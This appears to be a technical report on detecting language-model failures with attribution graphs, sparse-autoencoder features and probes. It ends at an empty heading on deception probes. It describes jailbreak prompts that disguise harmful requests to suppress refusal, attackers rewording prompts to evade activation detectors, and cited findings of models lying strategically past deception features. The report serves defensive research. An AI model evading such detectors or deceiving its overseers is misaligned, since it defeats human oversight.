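# Circuit Tracing and Activation Signatures as Ways to Diagnose Language-Model Failures

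## Features, probes and attribution graphs

Circuit tracing and activation signatures are two ways of diagnosing a language model's failures from the numbers it computes internally. These failures are mainly hallucinations (false statements the model makes up), jailbreaks (prompts worded to make the model comply with a request it would normally refuse) and reasoning errors. An activation is the numerical value that a component of the model takes while processing an input, and an activation signature is a pattern of these values that researchers use as a sign of a particular failure. Circuit tracing also estimates how the active components influenced one another and the output. It takes much more computation, so it matters whether it detects failures more reliably or mainly explains them better.

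A hallucination by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, illustrates the difference. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model to name a paper by the deep-learning researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it apologised and named nothing. The team had already found relevant features, which are learned units that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. "Can't answer" features are active when the model declines for lack of information, and "known answer" and "known entity" features are active for people and topics it has information about. On the Karpathy question, several "known" features were active, though more weakly than on a question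 about Michael Jordan.

An activation-based detector would reduce this case to a number, for example by raising an alarm whenever a "known entity" feature stays below a threshold. A low threshold would let the false answer through, because the model did recognise Karpathy's name, while a higher one might catch it. An attribution graph would instead show that Karpathy's name activates the "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features that would otherwise have produced an apology. The graph explains the mistake well, but it doesn't show whether the answer is false. Much the same graph, with larger numbers, describes the model's correct answer about Jordan.

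### Inside the model

Language models of this kind are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Every layer updates the hidden state in two stages. Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes each position separately. If x is the hidden state at the start of a layer, then

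x′ = x + (the sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ passes to the next layer. Both stages add to the hidden state and neither overwrites it, so at any point it equals the sum of the starting value and everything the earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The additions are what make tracing possible, since one can work out how much of a later component's input came from each earlier component.

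The individual neurons of an MLP make poor units for this purpose, because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to rewrite the hidden state as a small number of active features. It computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, z is the list of feature activations and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, usually with a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most entries of z to zero. Each feature therefore has two vectors: an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines how active it becomes, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which is what it contributes to the output. The list of features is long. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, a paper on an open-source tracing library, note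 that it is often 32 or more times as long as the hidden state.

A transcoder has the same architecture as an SAE but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore stand in for a step of the model's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the model. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that tracing from an SAE feature before an MLP to one after it means accounting for a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and that the result changes with every input. A transcoder's features link the MLP's input to its output, so the tracing can go through them instead of the neurons. Transcoder features also seem to be about as interpretable as SAE features. Dunefsky et al. inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a small model, without knowing which kind each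 was, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

People or other language models give features labels such as "known entity" after examining the texts on which each feature is most active. As a shortcut for early layers, Dunefsky and colleagues also calculated how strongly each token in the vocabulary would directly activate a feature. For one feature in the small model GPT-2, the top tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for Polish surnames.

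### Detectors that use activations

The simplest detector is a threshold on one feature. A researcher picks a feature that looks relevant and treats any activation beyond a chosen level as a sign of failure. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso et al., 2025) supplied a natural candidate by using SAEs to find directions in the hidden state that detect whether a model recognises an entity it can recall facts about. The researcher only has to choose the feature and the level, and anyone can see what triggered an alarm. But one feature often covers only part of a concept. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) tested twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

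A linear probe on features gets around this by using many features at once. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict a label, such as "harmful" or "incorrect". The linear kind gives every feature a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Training picks the weights w and the constant b so that p is high on labelled failures and low on everything else. Researchers can still inspect the weights, because each belongs to a feature they can label. But with thousands of features and only a few hundred labelled examples, the fit can easily depend on chance patterns in the sample.

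The third detector is a linear probe on the raw hidden state. It uses the same formula with x in place of z and doesn't require training an SAE. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built one as a baseline for catching wrong steps in a model's written-out reasoning. They averaged the hidden state over the tokens of a step and trained a logistic regression on the average. A version that used only the last token did slightly worse. A raw probe can use information that an SAE would fail to reconstruct, but its weights apply to unlabeled numbers, so when it flags an error, it doesn't indicate the reason.

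### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output, typically the next token. Building one starts with a replacement model, in which transcoders replace the MLPs. Each transcoder can work within a single layer, or its features can take input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues use this second, "cross-layer" design, and the version that Anthropic built for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. A graph can also use ordinary MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, as in *ADAG* (2026), a pipeline that also automatically describes the graph's parts.

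Transcoders only approximate the MLPs they replace, and their errors can compound from layer to layer, so the second step adds error nodes. If m is an MLP's true output on this prompt and m̂ is the transcoder's approximation, the error node adds the difference, m − m̂, as a constant. The corrected model's output then exactly matches the original model's on this prompt, but not on others, because the errors differ between inputs. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

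Next, the researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and the model uses the denominators to normalise the scale of the hidden state. Freezing them makes the input to every feature a linear function of the features before it. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show information moving from one token to another, but not why attention moved it.

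With the model in this form the edges are straightforward. For a source feature and a later target feature at the same token position, Dunefsky and colleagues give the edge as

A = a × (d · e)

where a is the source's activation, d its decoder vector and e the target's encoder vector. The activation depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the trained weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

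In a toy example with invented values, the residual stream has three numbers. A "known answer" feature has activation 3 and decoder vector (0.2, −0.5, 0.4), and a later "can't answer" feature has encoder vector (1, 2, 0). The dot product of the two vectors is 0.2 × 1 + (−0.5) × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = −0.8, so the edge between the features is 3 × (−0.8) = −2.4. The only other edge into "can't answer" is +2.0, from a feature that is active in any conversation with an assistant. The total is −0.4, which is below zero, so "can't answer" stays inactive. If a researcher turns the "known answer" feature down to 0.5, its edge shrinks to −0.4, the total rises to +1.6 and "can't answer" becomes active. Lindsey and colleagues saw this pattern in the real model. When they strongly suppressed the "known answer" features on the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually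 declined to answer.

In real graphs, edges can also run through attention heads, from one token position to another. Since attention is frozen, each such route multiplies by a fixed matrix. The general formula is A = a × (dᵀJe), where J is the sum of the matrices for all routes between the two features. Software computes these values with one backward pass through the frozen model for each target node. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The graph omits inactive features by default, but the explanation of the Karpathy case depends on one. Researchers have to add such features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

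Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the last step is pruning. The algorithm of Ameisen and colleagues takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies these shares along every path to the output and sums over the paths. If a feature supplies half of a node's input, and that node supplies 40% of the output's input, the feature has an influence of 0.2 along that path. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. The default settings keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. The team chose these cut-offs by hand and calls them arbitrary. For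 larger graphs, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also limits the calculation to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person then labels features and merges similar ones into groups, or "supernodes", which is slow and partly subjective. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model for this work, with useful results on a limited set of tasks, though its grouping method doesn't account for where in the prompt a feature was active or how influence flows between features. Longer outputs are also a problem because each graph explains a single token. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) addresses this by tracing selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and building a compact graph for each sentence.

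### Scoring a detector

Probes, thresholds and classifiers trained on graphs all score each example, and the same three measures apply to all of them. Suppose a detector ranks ten answers from most to least suspicious, and the only two hallucinations come first and fourth.

AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random failure above a random non-failure. Pairing each of the two hallucinations with each of the eight correct answers gives 16 pairs. The detector scores the first hallucination above all eight correct answers and the second above six, so its AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

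AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision (the share of alarms that are real failures) against recall (the share of failures caught). A common estimate is the average of the precision at each failure in the ranking. Here precision is 1/1 at the first hallucination and 2/4 at the second, so the average is 75%. A random ranking would score around 20%, the share of failures in the set.

FPR@95 is the share of non-failures that a detector wrongly flags when it is set to catch 95% of failures, so lower is better. With two hallucinations, the detector must catch both, which requires lowering the threshold to include the fourth-ranked answer. It then also flags two of the eight correct answers, so FPR@95 is 25%.

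The measures diverge when failures are rare. If we replace each correct answer in the example with ten copies of itself, AUROC and FPR@95 do not change. But the second hallucination drops to 22nd place, where precision is only 2/22, or 9%, and the AUPR falls to about 55%. Zhao and colleagues' graph-based classifier showed a similar gap on a set of logic problems where only 0.2% of the reasoning steps were wrong. Its AUROC was 75.87% and its AUPR was 0.97%. It ranked steps much better than chance, but nearly all the steps it flagged would have been correct.

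### Detection, explanation and cause

These scores measure detection, or how well a method separates failures from non-failures. An explanation describes the steps the model took to reach its output. To show that a step caused the output, a researcher has to intervene by changing an internal activation during a run and checking whether the behaviour changes.

Detecting a failure and influencing the model's answer are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A probe might detect hallucinations by responding to rare surnames that appeared alongside them in its training examples. It would score well on similar data even if the surname features played no part in producing the false answers. Conversely, features for ordinary dialogue between a user and an assistant feed the "can't answer" features in every conversation, so switching them off could well change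 an answer. But they can't be used to detect false answers, because they are active whether the answer is true or false.

An attribution graph is a kind of explanation. It describes the replacement model, and Lindsey and colleagues use it to form hypotheses about the original model, which they then test by intervention. They give most weight to effects on the original model's output. The suppression experiment on the Karpathy question is one such test, and it supports the claim that misplaced recognition helped cause the false answer.

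Some evidence suggests that graphs carry causal information that activation levels lack. Hanna and colleagues point out that many active features do not affect the output, and *CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes features that "merely activate" from those that drive the result. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in turn and recorded how far the model's predictions shifted. A feature's influence in the graph predicted the shift best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation. I would not read this as evidence about detection, though.

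The experiment ranks the features within a prompt by importance, but only a test on labelled failures can show whether graphs distinguish wrong outputs from right ones.

### What robustness can mean

A detector can score well on held-out examples from its own training set and still fail in use, because the data there differ from its training data. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, and whether a detector counts as robust depends on which shift they mean.

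The mildest shift is a change of topic or task. A probe trained on questions about athletes may not work on questions about scientific papers. AUROC may not reflect the full drop in performance, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises on the new topic, the order may stay the same while the old threshold flags nearly everything.

Moving a detector to a different model is harder. A threshold on one SAE feature has no direct counterpart in another model, whose features come from a separate training run, and the weights of a probe on raw activations are just as specific to their model. At best, the same method can be used to train a new detector. Summary properties of an attribution graph, such as the number of active features or the density of connections, are defined the same way in every model, but they may not relate to errors in the same way.

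Deliberate evasion is the hardest test for a detector. An attacker may search for wording that keeps a harmful request from activating the features the detector uses, and average performance on ordinary prompts says little about how well the detector withstands such attempts. Tracing can also fail on unusual inputs. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace a model's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not follow the refusal back to its source.

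## What graphs can add to activations in theory

An attack can succeed while a "harmful request" feature stays fully active, as long as the feature no longer affects the answer. A threshold on that feature will then give the same reading whether the model refuses or complies. Attribution graphs might do better because their edges measure a feature's effects as well as its activity. The main objection is that everything in a graph can be computed from the activations.

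### Active features that have no effect

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the problem with a small hand-built network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j exactly for every input, yet changing that unit would never change the output. With inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. An attribution graph multiplies each activation by its output weight, which gives edges of 0, 9 and 0.

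Networks that learn from data also carry information they do not use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained recurrent networks on synthetic tasks and found that a probe could read a property from the networks well above chance, even when the property was random noise. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes and then testing those hypotheses by other means, such as intervention. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe that is expressive enough can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even where the activations hold no information about the property.

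*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between what a probe can read and what affects the answer in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The team took a probe that reads truthfulness from one layer and told the model to judge statements deceptively. They ranked the layer's 16,384 SAE features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, although chance would give fewer than one. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The contrast was weaker when the team chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). These results come from one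 probe on one layer of one model, so the exact percentages shouldn't be given much weight.

A probe can detect errors through a feature that the model ignores, as long as the feature and the errors keep occurring together. If they do only because something else produced both in the training data, they may not occur together in new data. An edge in the graph depends on the prompt, so it would at least show that a feature no longer had an effect. But as the Karpathy case showed, it wouldn't show whether the answer was wrong.

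### One output, several routes

A model can also reach the same output by different routes. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates this with a thought experiment (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge"). A model predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. It may predict an image of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have swapped it for a fake. ARC proposes to explain the prediction on cases without tampering, then check whether the same explanation covers each new case. This would detect unusual processing, which can occur even when the input looks ordinary.

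ARC's examples for language models are closer to the failures this report covers. When a model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly, the model may lack the correct answer, or it may be portraying the character as not knowing it. A hallucination detector should flag only the first case, even though the text could be identical in both.

A detector may not need edges. In one of ARC's toy problems, a square detector sometimes fires because four stray lines happen to form a square, and ARC hopes to separate these cases from real squares by looking at the activations. The proposal was theoretical, and ARC did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether mechanisms can be separated with a reasonable amount of computation. In the experiments in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*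 (2025), no detector worked across all the models and tasks.

### A worked example

As an example with invented values, suppose that a "harmful request" feature has activation 4 in three prompts, and that a refusal feature needs a total input of at least 1.0 to become active. The plain prompt asks outright for something harmful. The disguised prompt wraps the request in a story, so attention passes on much less of the harmful-request feature's activation. The last prompt uses the same disguise, but the chatbot's operator has added a rule against the topic, and a feature for that rule also adds to the refusal feature's input.

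| Prompt | "Harmful request" activation | Share passed on by attention | Contribution to refusal | Contribution from the rule | Total input to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Disguised | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Disguised, with rule | 4 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The "harmful request" feature exceeds a threshold of 3 on both the plain and the disguised prompt, although the model refuses the plain one and complies with the disguised one. The edge from that feature to the refusal feature distinguishes the two prompts, with a weight of 2.0 for the plain prompt and 0.2 for the disguised one. But a probe on the refusal feature distinguishes them too, because that feature is active only on the plain prompt. The refusal feature sums its inputs, so its activation already reflects the edges, and nobody has to compute them separately.

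Although the "harmful request" and refusal features have the same activations in the prompt with the rule as in the plain prompt, and the model again refuses, the edges show that this refusal depends almost entirely on the rule. If the operator deleted the rule, the total would drop to 0.2 and the model would comply. A probe on the two features would miss this weakness, but one that also read the rule feature or the attention weights would catch it.

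### The information argument

In this example, some set of activations always separates the cases that the edges separate. The same holds for any fixed model. Let H stand for the complete activations on a text, meaning the hidden states at every layer and token. The attention patterns, the feature activations and the error nodes all follow from H and from the fixed weights of the model and its transcoders. So do the edges, which He and colleagues, like others, compute from a frozen forward pass. The whole graph G is therefore a function of H:

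G = g(H)

If Y records whether the output is a failure, the data-processing inequality gives

I(G; Y) ≤ I(H; Y)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state the general rule: no function of some data can have more mutual information with a label than the data have. The reason is easy to see here. Anyone who has H can compute G from it. So for every detector f that works on graphs there is a detector f(g(H)) that works on activations and gives each example exactly the same score.

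If the plain and disguised prompts above are equally common, the activation of "harmful request" provides 0 bits about whether the model will refuse. The edge and the refusal feature each provide 1 bit, which is enough to determine whether it will.

The closest published argument is about SAEs. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2025) points out that an SAE's reconstruction encodes strictly less about a token than the original hidden state, and uses this to explain why SAE features underperform at detecting concepts the researcher has already specified. The extension to attribution graphs follows from how researchers build them, but it is not a published result. Pruning strengthens the argument, since a pruned graph is a function of the full one.

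Taken alone, though, the argument would also count against probes. Activations are a function of the text, so by the same inequality, a probe's output can't contain more information about a failure than the text does. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied the inequality to probes and, according to *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), concluded that probing is not meaningful. Hewitt et al. conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong measure. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain version does, but only the plain version is useful to someone without the key.

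### What a better form can offer

Xu and colleagues replace mutual information with a measure of usable information, which depends on the predictors available. If V is a set of predictors, such as all linear probes, then the usable information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest average log loss (a measure of prediction error) that any predictor in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X. If V contains every possible function, their difference is ordinary mutual information. If V is limited, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, so computation can create usable information, as decryption does.

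Edges could do the same for a linear probe. Suppose the probe's only inputs are the activation of "harmful request" and the share of it that attention passes on. The product of the two is the contribution to refusal, and the model refuses when that contribution exceeds 1.0. An activation of 10 with a share of 0.05 contributes 0.5, and an activation of 2 with a share of 0.45 contributes 0.9, so the model complies with both prompts. An activation of 6 with a share of 0.25 contributes 1.5, so the model refuses. But 6 is halfway between 10 and 2, and 0.25 is halfway between 0.05 and 0.45, so a linear probe has to score the refused prompt halfway between the other two and can't score it above both. A threshold of 1.0 on the edge classifies all three prompts correctly, because the edge is already the product.

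A more flexible probe could learn to multiply, but it would need labelled examples. An attribution graph takes the multiplication from the model's own weights and also draws on what the transcoders learned from unlabelled text. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) shows that the data-processing inequality also fails for a learner with limited data, so processing can make the same data more informative to that learner. In Xu et al.'s error bound, the uncertainty of an estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the predictors. If graphs allow a simpler classifier, the benefit should be largest when labels are scarce.

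The theoretical advantage of graphs may not appear in practice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) expected SAE features to help when labels were scarce or wrong, classes were unbalanced, or the data had shifted. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes across 113 classification datasets. They tested features without edges, but their result is still a reason not to assume that an interpretable form is easier to learn from.

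There is less evidence on edges. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined failures on realistic benchmarks, including 23 with detailed attribution graphs, and found no single structural property that divided them into clean clusters. The sample was small, and sorting failures into types is a different task from separating failures from successes. A classifier might also succeed by combining several properties that fail individually.

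Neither theoretical result guarantees better transfer to new data, and a graph has the same weaknesses as the features it is built from. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the prompts into French, the feature stayed inactive and the AUROC fell to 0.64. An edge is the source feature's activation multiplied by other terms, so every edge from an inactive feature is zero.

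Graphs could also help detection indirectly. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones, and the same may hold for graphs. In the worked example, someone who traced a few prompts would learn that the refusal feature and the rule feature matter. They could then monitor those features with a probe that takes little compute, without building any more graphs.

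### Why ordinary probes may still lose

The information argument compares graphs with the complete activations, but few real probes use all of them. A typical probe reads one layer, at the last token or averaged over many tokens. If it reads a layer before the refusal feature, it may find little difference between the plain and disguised prompts. Averaging can also hide a signal. A feature with activation 1.0 on one token out of 50 and 0 on the others averages 0.02, which can easily be lost in ordinary variation. Zhao and colleagues' baseline for reasoning errors averaged the hidden state over each step, whereas a graph keeps separate nodes for each token.

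What a probe detects also depends on its training labels. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compared two probes on the same hidden states. One was trained on whether the final answer was correct, and in the larger model it missed 81% of one type of failure and 47% of another. The other was trained on how often the model succeeded when it continued from its incorrect attempts, and for that probe the second type was harder to detect. So when a graph-based detector catches an error that a probe missed, the hidden states may still have contained the information needed to catch it.

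### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison should give both detectors the same layers and tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes and ordinary probes only the last token, the SAE probes won on just 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation across all tokens raised their win rate to 19.6%. The rate fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also draw on all tokens, through a learned weighting, so more than half of the apparent wins had depended on limiting the ordinary probes to the last token.

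It should also use the same classifier with and without edges. Comparing a graph classifier with a linear probe can't isolate the edges if the two also differ in their layers, tokens and type of classifier. The conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues offers a template. For baseline data B and additional data R, they calculate

Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the performance of a probe, the brackets join two lists of inputs into one, and zeros take the place of R in the comparison run. For graphs, B would be the activations of all the nodes and R would be the edges. This avoids penalising edges for lacking information that the activations already supply. Shuffling the edges between examples would be a useful further control, because the classifier would still receive realistic numbers, but from the wrong prompts.

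Kantamneni et al. also avoid choosing the best method by its test score. They add the new method to the existing ones, choose the best on validation data, and report only that method's score on the test data. The same procedure would measure whether access to graphs leads to a better detector.

The test data must also differ from the training data, and the detector and its threshold must be frozen beforehand. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, so these are natural places to test whether graphs do better. But some probes still work when the data changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) froze a probe for errors in which a model incorrectly links details in a prompt, then tested it with new vocabulary, new distracting text and a new level of interference. Under each change, the probe still outperformed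 the model's own confidence on all six models, by an average of 0.10. A graph would have to beat a probe that holds up under such changes.

Repeating the comparison with different numbers of labels would show where any gain comes from. If edges help with 100 labelled failures but not with 10,000, they mainly reduce the number of labels needed. If they still help with plentiful labels, the classifier probably can't compute the relevant products from the activations, and a more flexible classifier might do as well without edges. A gain that appears only on shifted data would be the best evidence that edges make a detector more robust.

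## How well feature thresholds and probes detect failures

A graph-based detector has to beat the best detector that uses activations alone. In most published comparisons, the best activation-only detector is a linear probe on the raw hidden state, which usually outperforms probes on SAE features. On data similar to their training examples, raw hidden-state probes often come close to a perfect AUROC of 1.0. On new data, their scores range from nearly as high to below 0.5, which is worse than guessing.

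### SAE features and raw hidden states compared

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat model Gemma 2 9B IT. They counted a prompt as harmful even if it was a jailbreak that worked, so the task was to recognise harmful requests rather than predict whether the model would refuse. The 4,046 training prompts came from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks and made others harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not used to train the probes.

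The linear probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on held-out prompts like those in training and 0.999 on prompts from a shifted distribution. Probes on a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features fit it, but they lost more accuracy than the raw-activation probe when the prompts changed. The team had expected them to lose less, since a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

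The SAEs did help the team find accidental differences between the two classes of prompts. One of the features that best separated the classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed such differences from the data before the final comparison. Smith and colleagues note that the linear probe would presumably have learned them too, so part of its success under distribution shift may be due to the SAEs.

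Kantamneni and colleagues tested a much wider range of tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core results on Llama-3.1-8B. With up to 1,024 training examples, SAE probes had the best validation scores on 14 of the 113 tasks, yet including them among the available methods slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also showed no consistent advantage with as few as two training examples, with positive examples making up 5% to 95% of the data, or with up to half of the labels flipped at random. On eight datasets with altered test prompts, such as translations or changed names, ordinary logistic regression generally performed better than SAE probes.

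The researchers did find one case where a single feature beat logistic regression on the hidden state. The feature was active on ungrammatical text, and they tested it on a dataset of sentences labelled for grammaticality. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, the feature matched the vote better than a probe on 128 features, which in turn beat logistic regression. This could matter for failure detection, where labels are often unreliable, but the experiment with randomly flipped labels showed no such benefit on average. A later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, describes several promising SAE results that disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

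The results on deception are similar. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared several probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts, but the probes were about equally good at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

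### How a feature signature fails

Often the concept is spread over several features, which researchers call feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. For the letter L, a probe with two features did much better than a probe with one, but for N one feature was enough. A related problem, feature absorption, occurs when a general feature is inactive in some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead.

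*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives an example of absorption in Gemma-2-2B. On the token "short", removing one feature reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits (the raw scores behind its output probabilities), while no other feature changed it by as much as 0.5. The removed feature, rather than the general first-letter feature, carried almost all the information about the letter, so a threshold on the general feature would miss this word. A wider SAE may not help, because *A is for Absorption* reports higher absorption rates in wider and sparser SAEs. But the review notes that these rates depend on three hand-set thresholds and cover only spelling. They do not measure how often absorption affects a concept such as harmful intent.

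AUROC can be high even when these gaps are damaging. Suppose a feature is active on 80% of hallucinations and never on a correct answer. Its AUROC is 0.9, because it ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer 80% of the time and ties the other 20%, and ties count as half. But catching 95% of the hallucinations requires a threshold of zero, which flags every answer, so FPR@95 is 100%. Adding features that are active on the other 20% of hallucinations would solve the problem.

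A feature can also predict a label by responding to something that is only correlated with it. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the best feature for identifying headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, with an AUROC of 0.782, responded to strings of numbers. Another feature, active mainly on punctuation, separated human-written from AI-written text with an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. The "known entity" features in the Karpathy example have a similar weakness because they respond to familiar names whether the answer is right or wrong.

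The dictionary may instead lack the concept altogether. To test this, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the hidden state. Its AUROC was lower than that of a probe on the original hidden state, by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on shifted ones. With a fine-tuned SAE, the gaps were 0.0024 and 0.039. The probe had access to everything the SAE preserved, so choosing too few features can't explain these gaps. The SAE must have discarded information that was useful mainly on shifted prompts. The team could not tell whether the model has a distinct concept of harmful intent that the SAE missed, or represents harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts with no feature of its own.

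Feature labels can also be misleading. Kantamneni et al. found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989 but had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors", so anyone searching the labels for Italy would have missed it. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) found that features labelled as deception failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. When the researchers ignored the labels and looked for features whose activity differed between responses to insider-trading prompts, they found some clear patterns.

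A label that fits its feature well is weak evidence that the feature reflects something the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on models with random weights. In many settings, the labels for these features predicted their activity about as well as the labels for features from trained models did. But the random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those from trained models became more abstract in later layers.

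### Harmful-request probes on unfamiliar prompts

Raw probes don't always transfer as well as the one at Google DeepMind. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from one of two other datasets. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but caught only 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of a new set of harmless prompts.

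One classifier for Gemma-3-27b-it flagged about 10% of the new harmless prompts and none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain these errors, because the flagged harmless prompts scored higher than every HarmBench request, and moving the threshold would not change that order.

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to wording. On the original datasets, a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate, so the probes could have done well without detecting harm itself. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also reworded the sentences, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as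 harmless. Alarming words also caused errors, with the probes flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

Smith and colleagues' probe scored 0.999 on the shifted test, which also included AdvBench. Their training set mixed disguised harmful requests with harmful-looking text that an added instruction had made harmless, and they had removed obvious formatting differences. A probe can't separate such examples by sentence form or alarming words alone. The training data probably accounts for much of the gap, but the two studies' probes also read different layers, and neither study isolates the data's effect.

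### Deception probes

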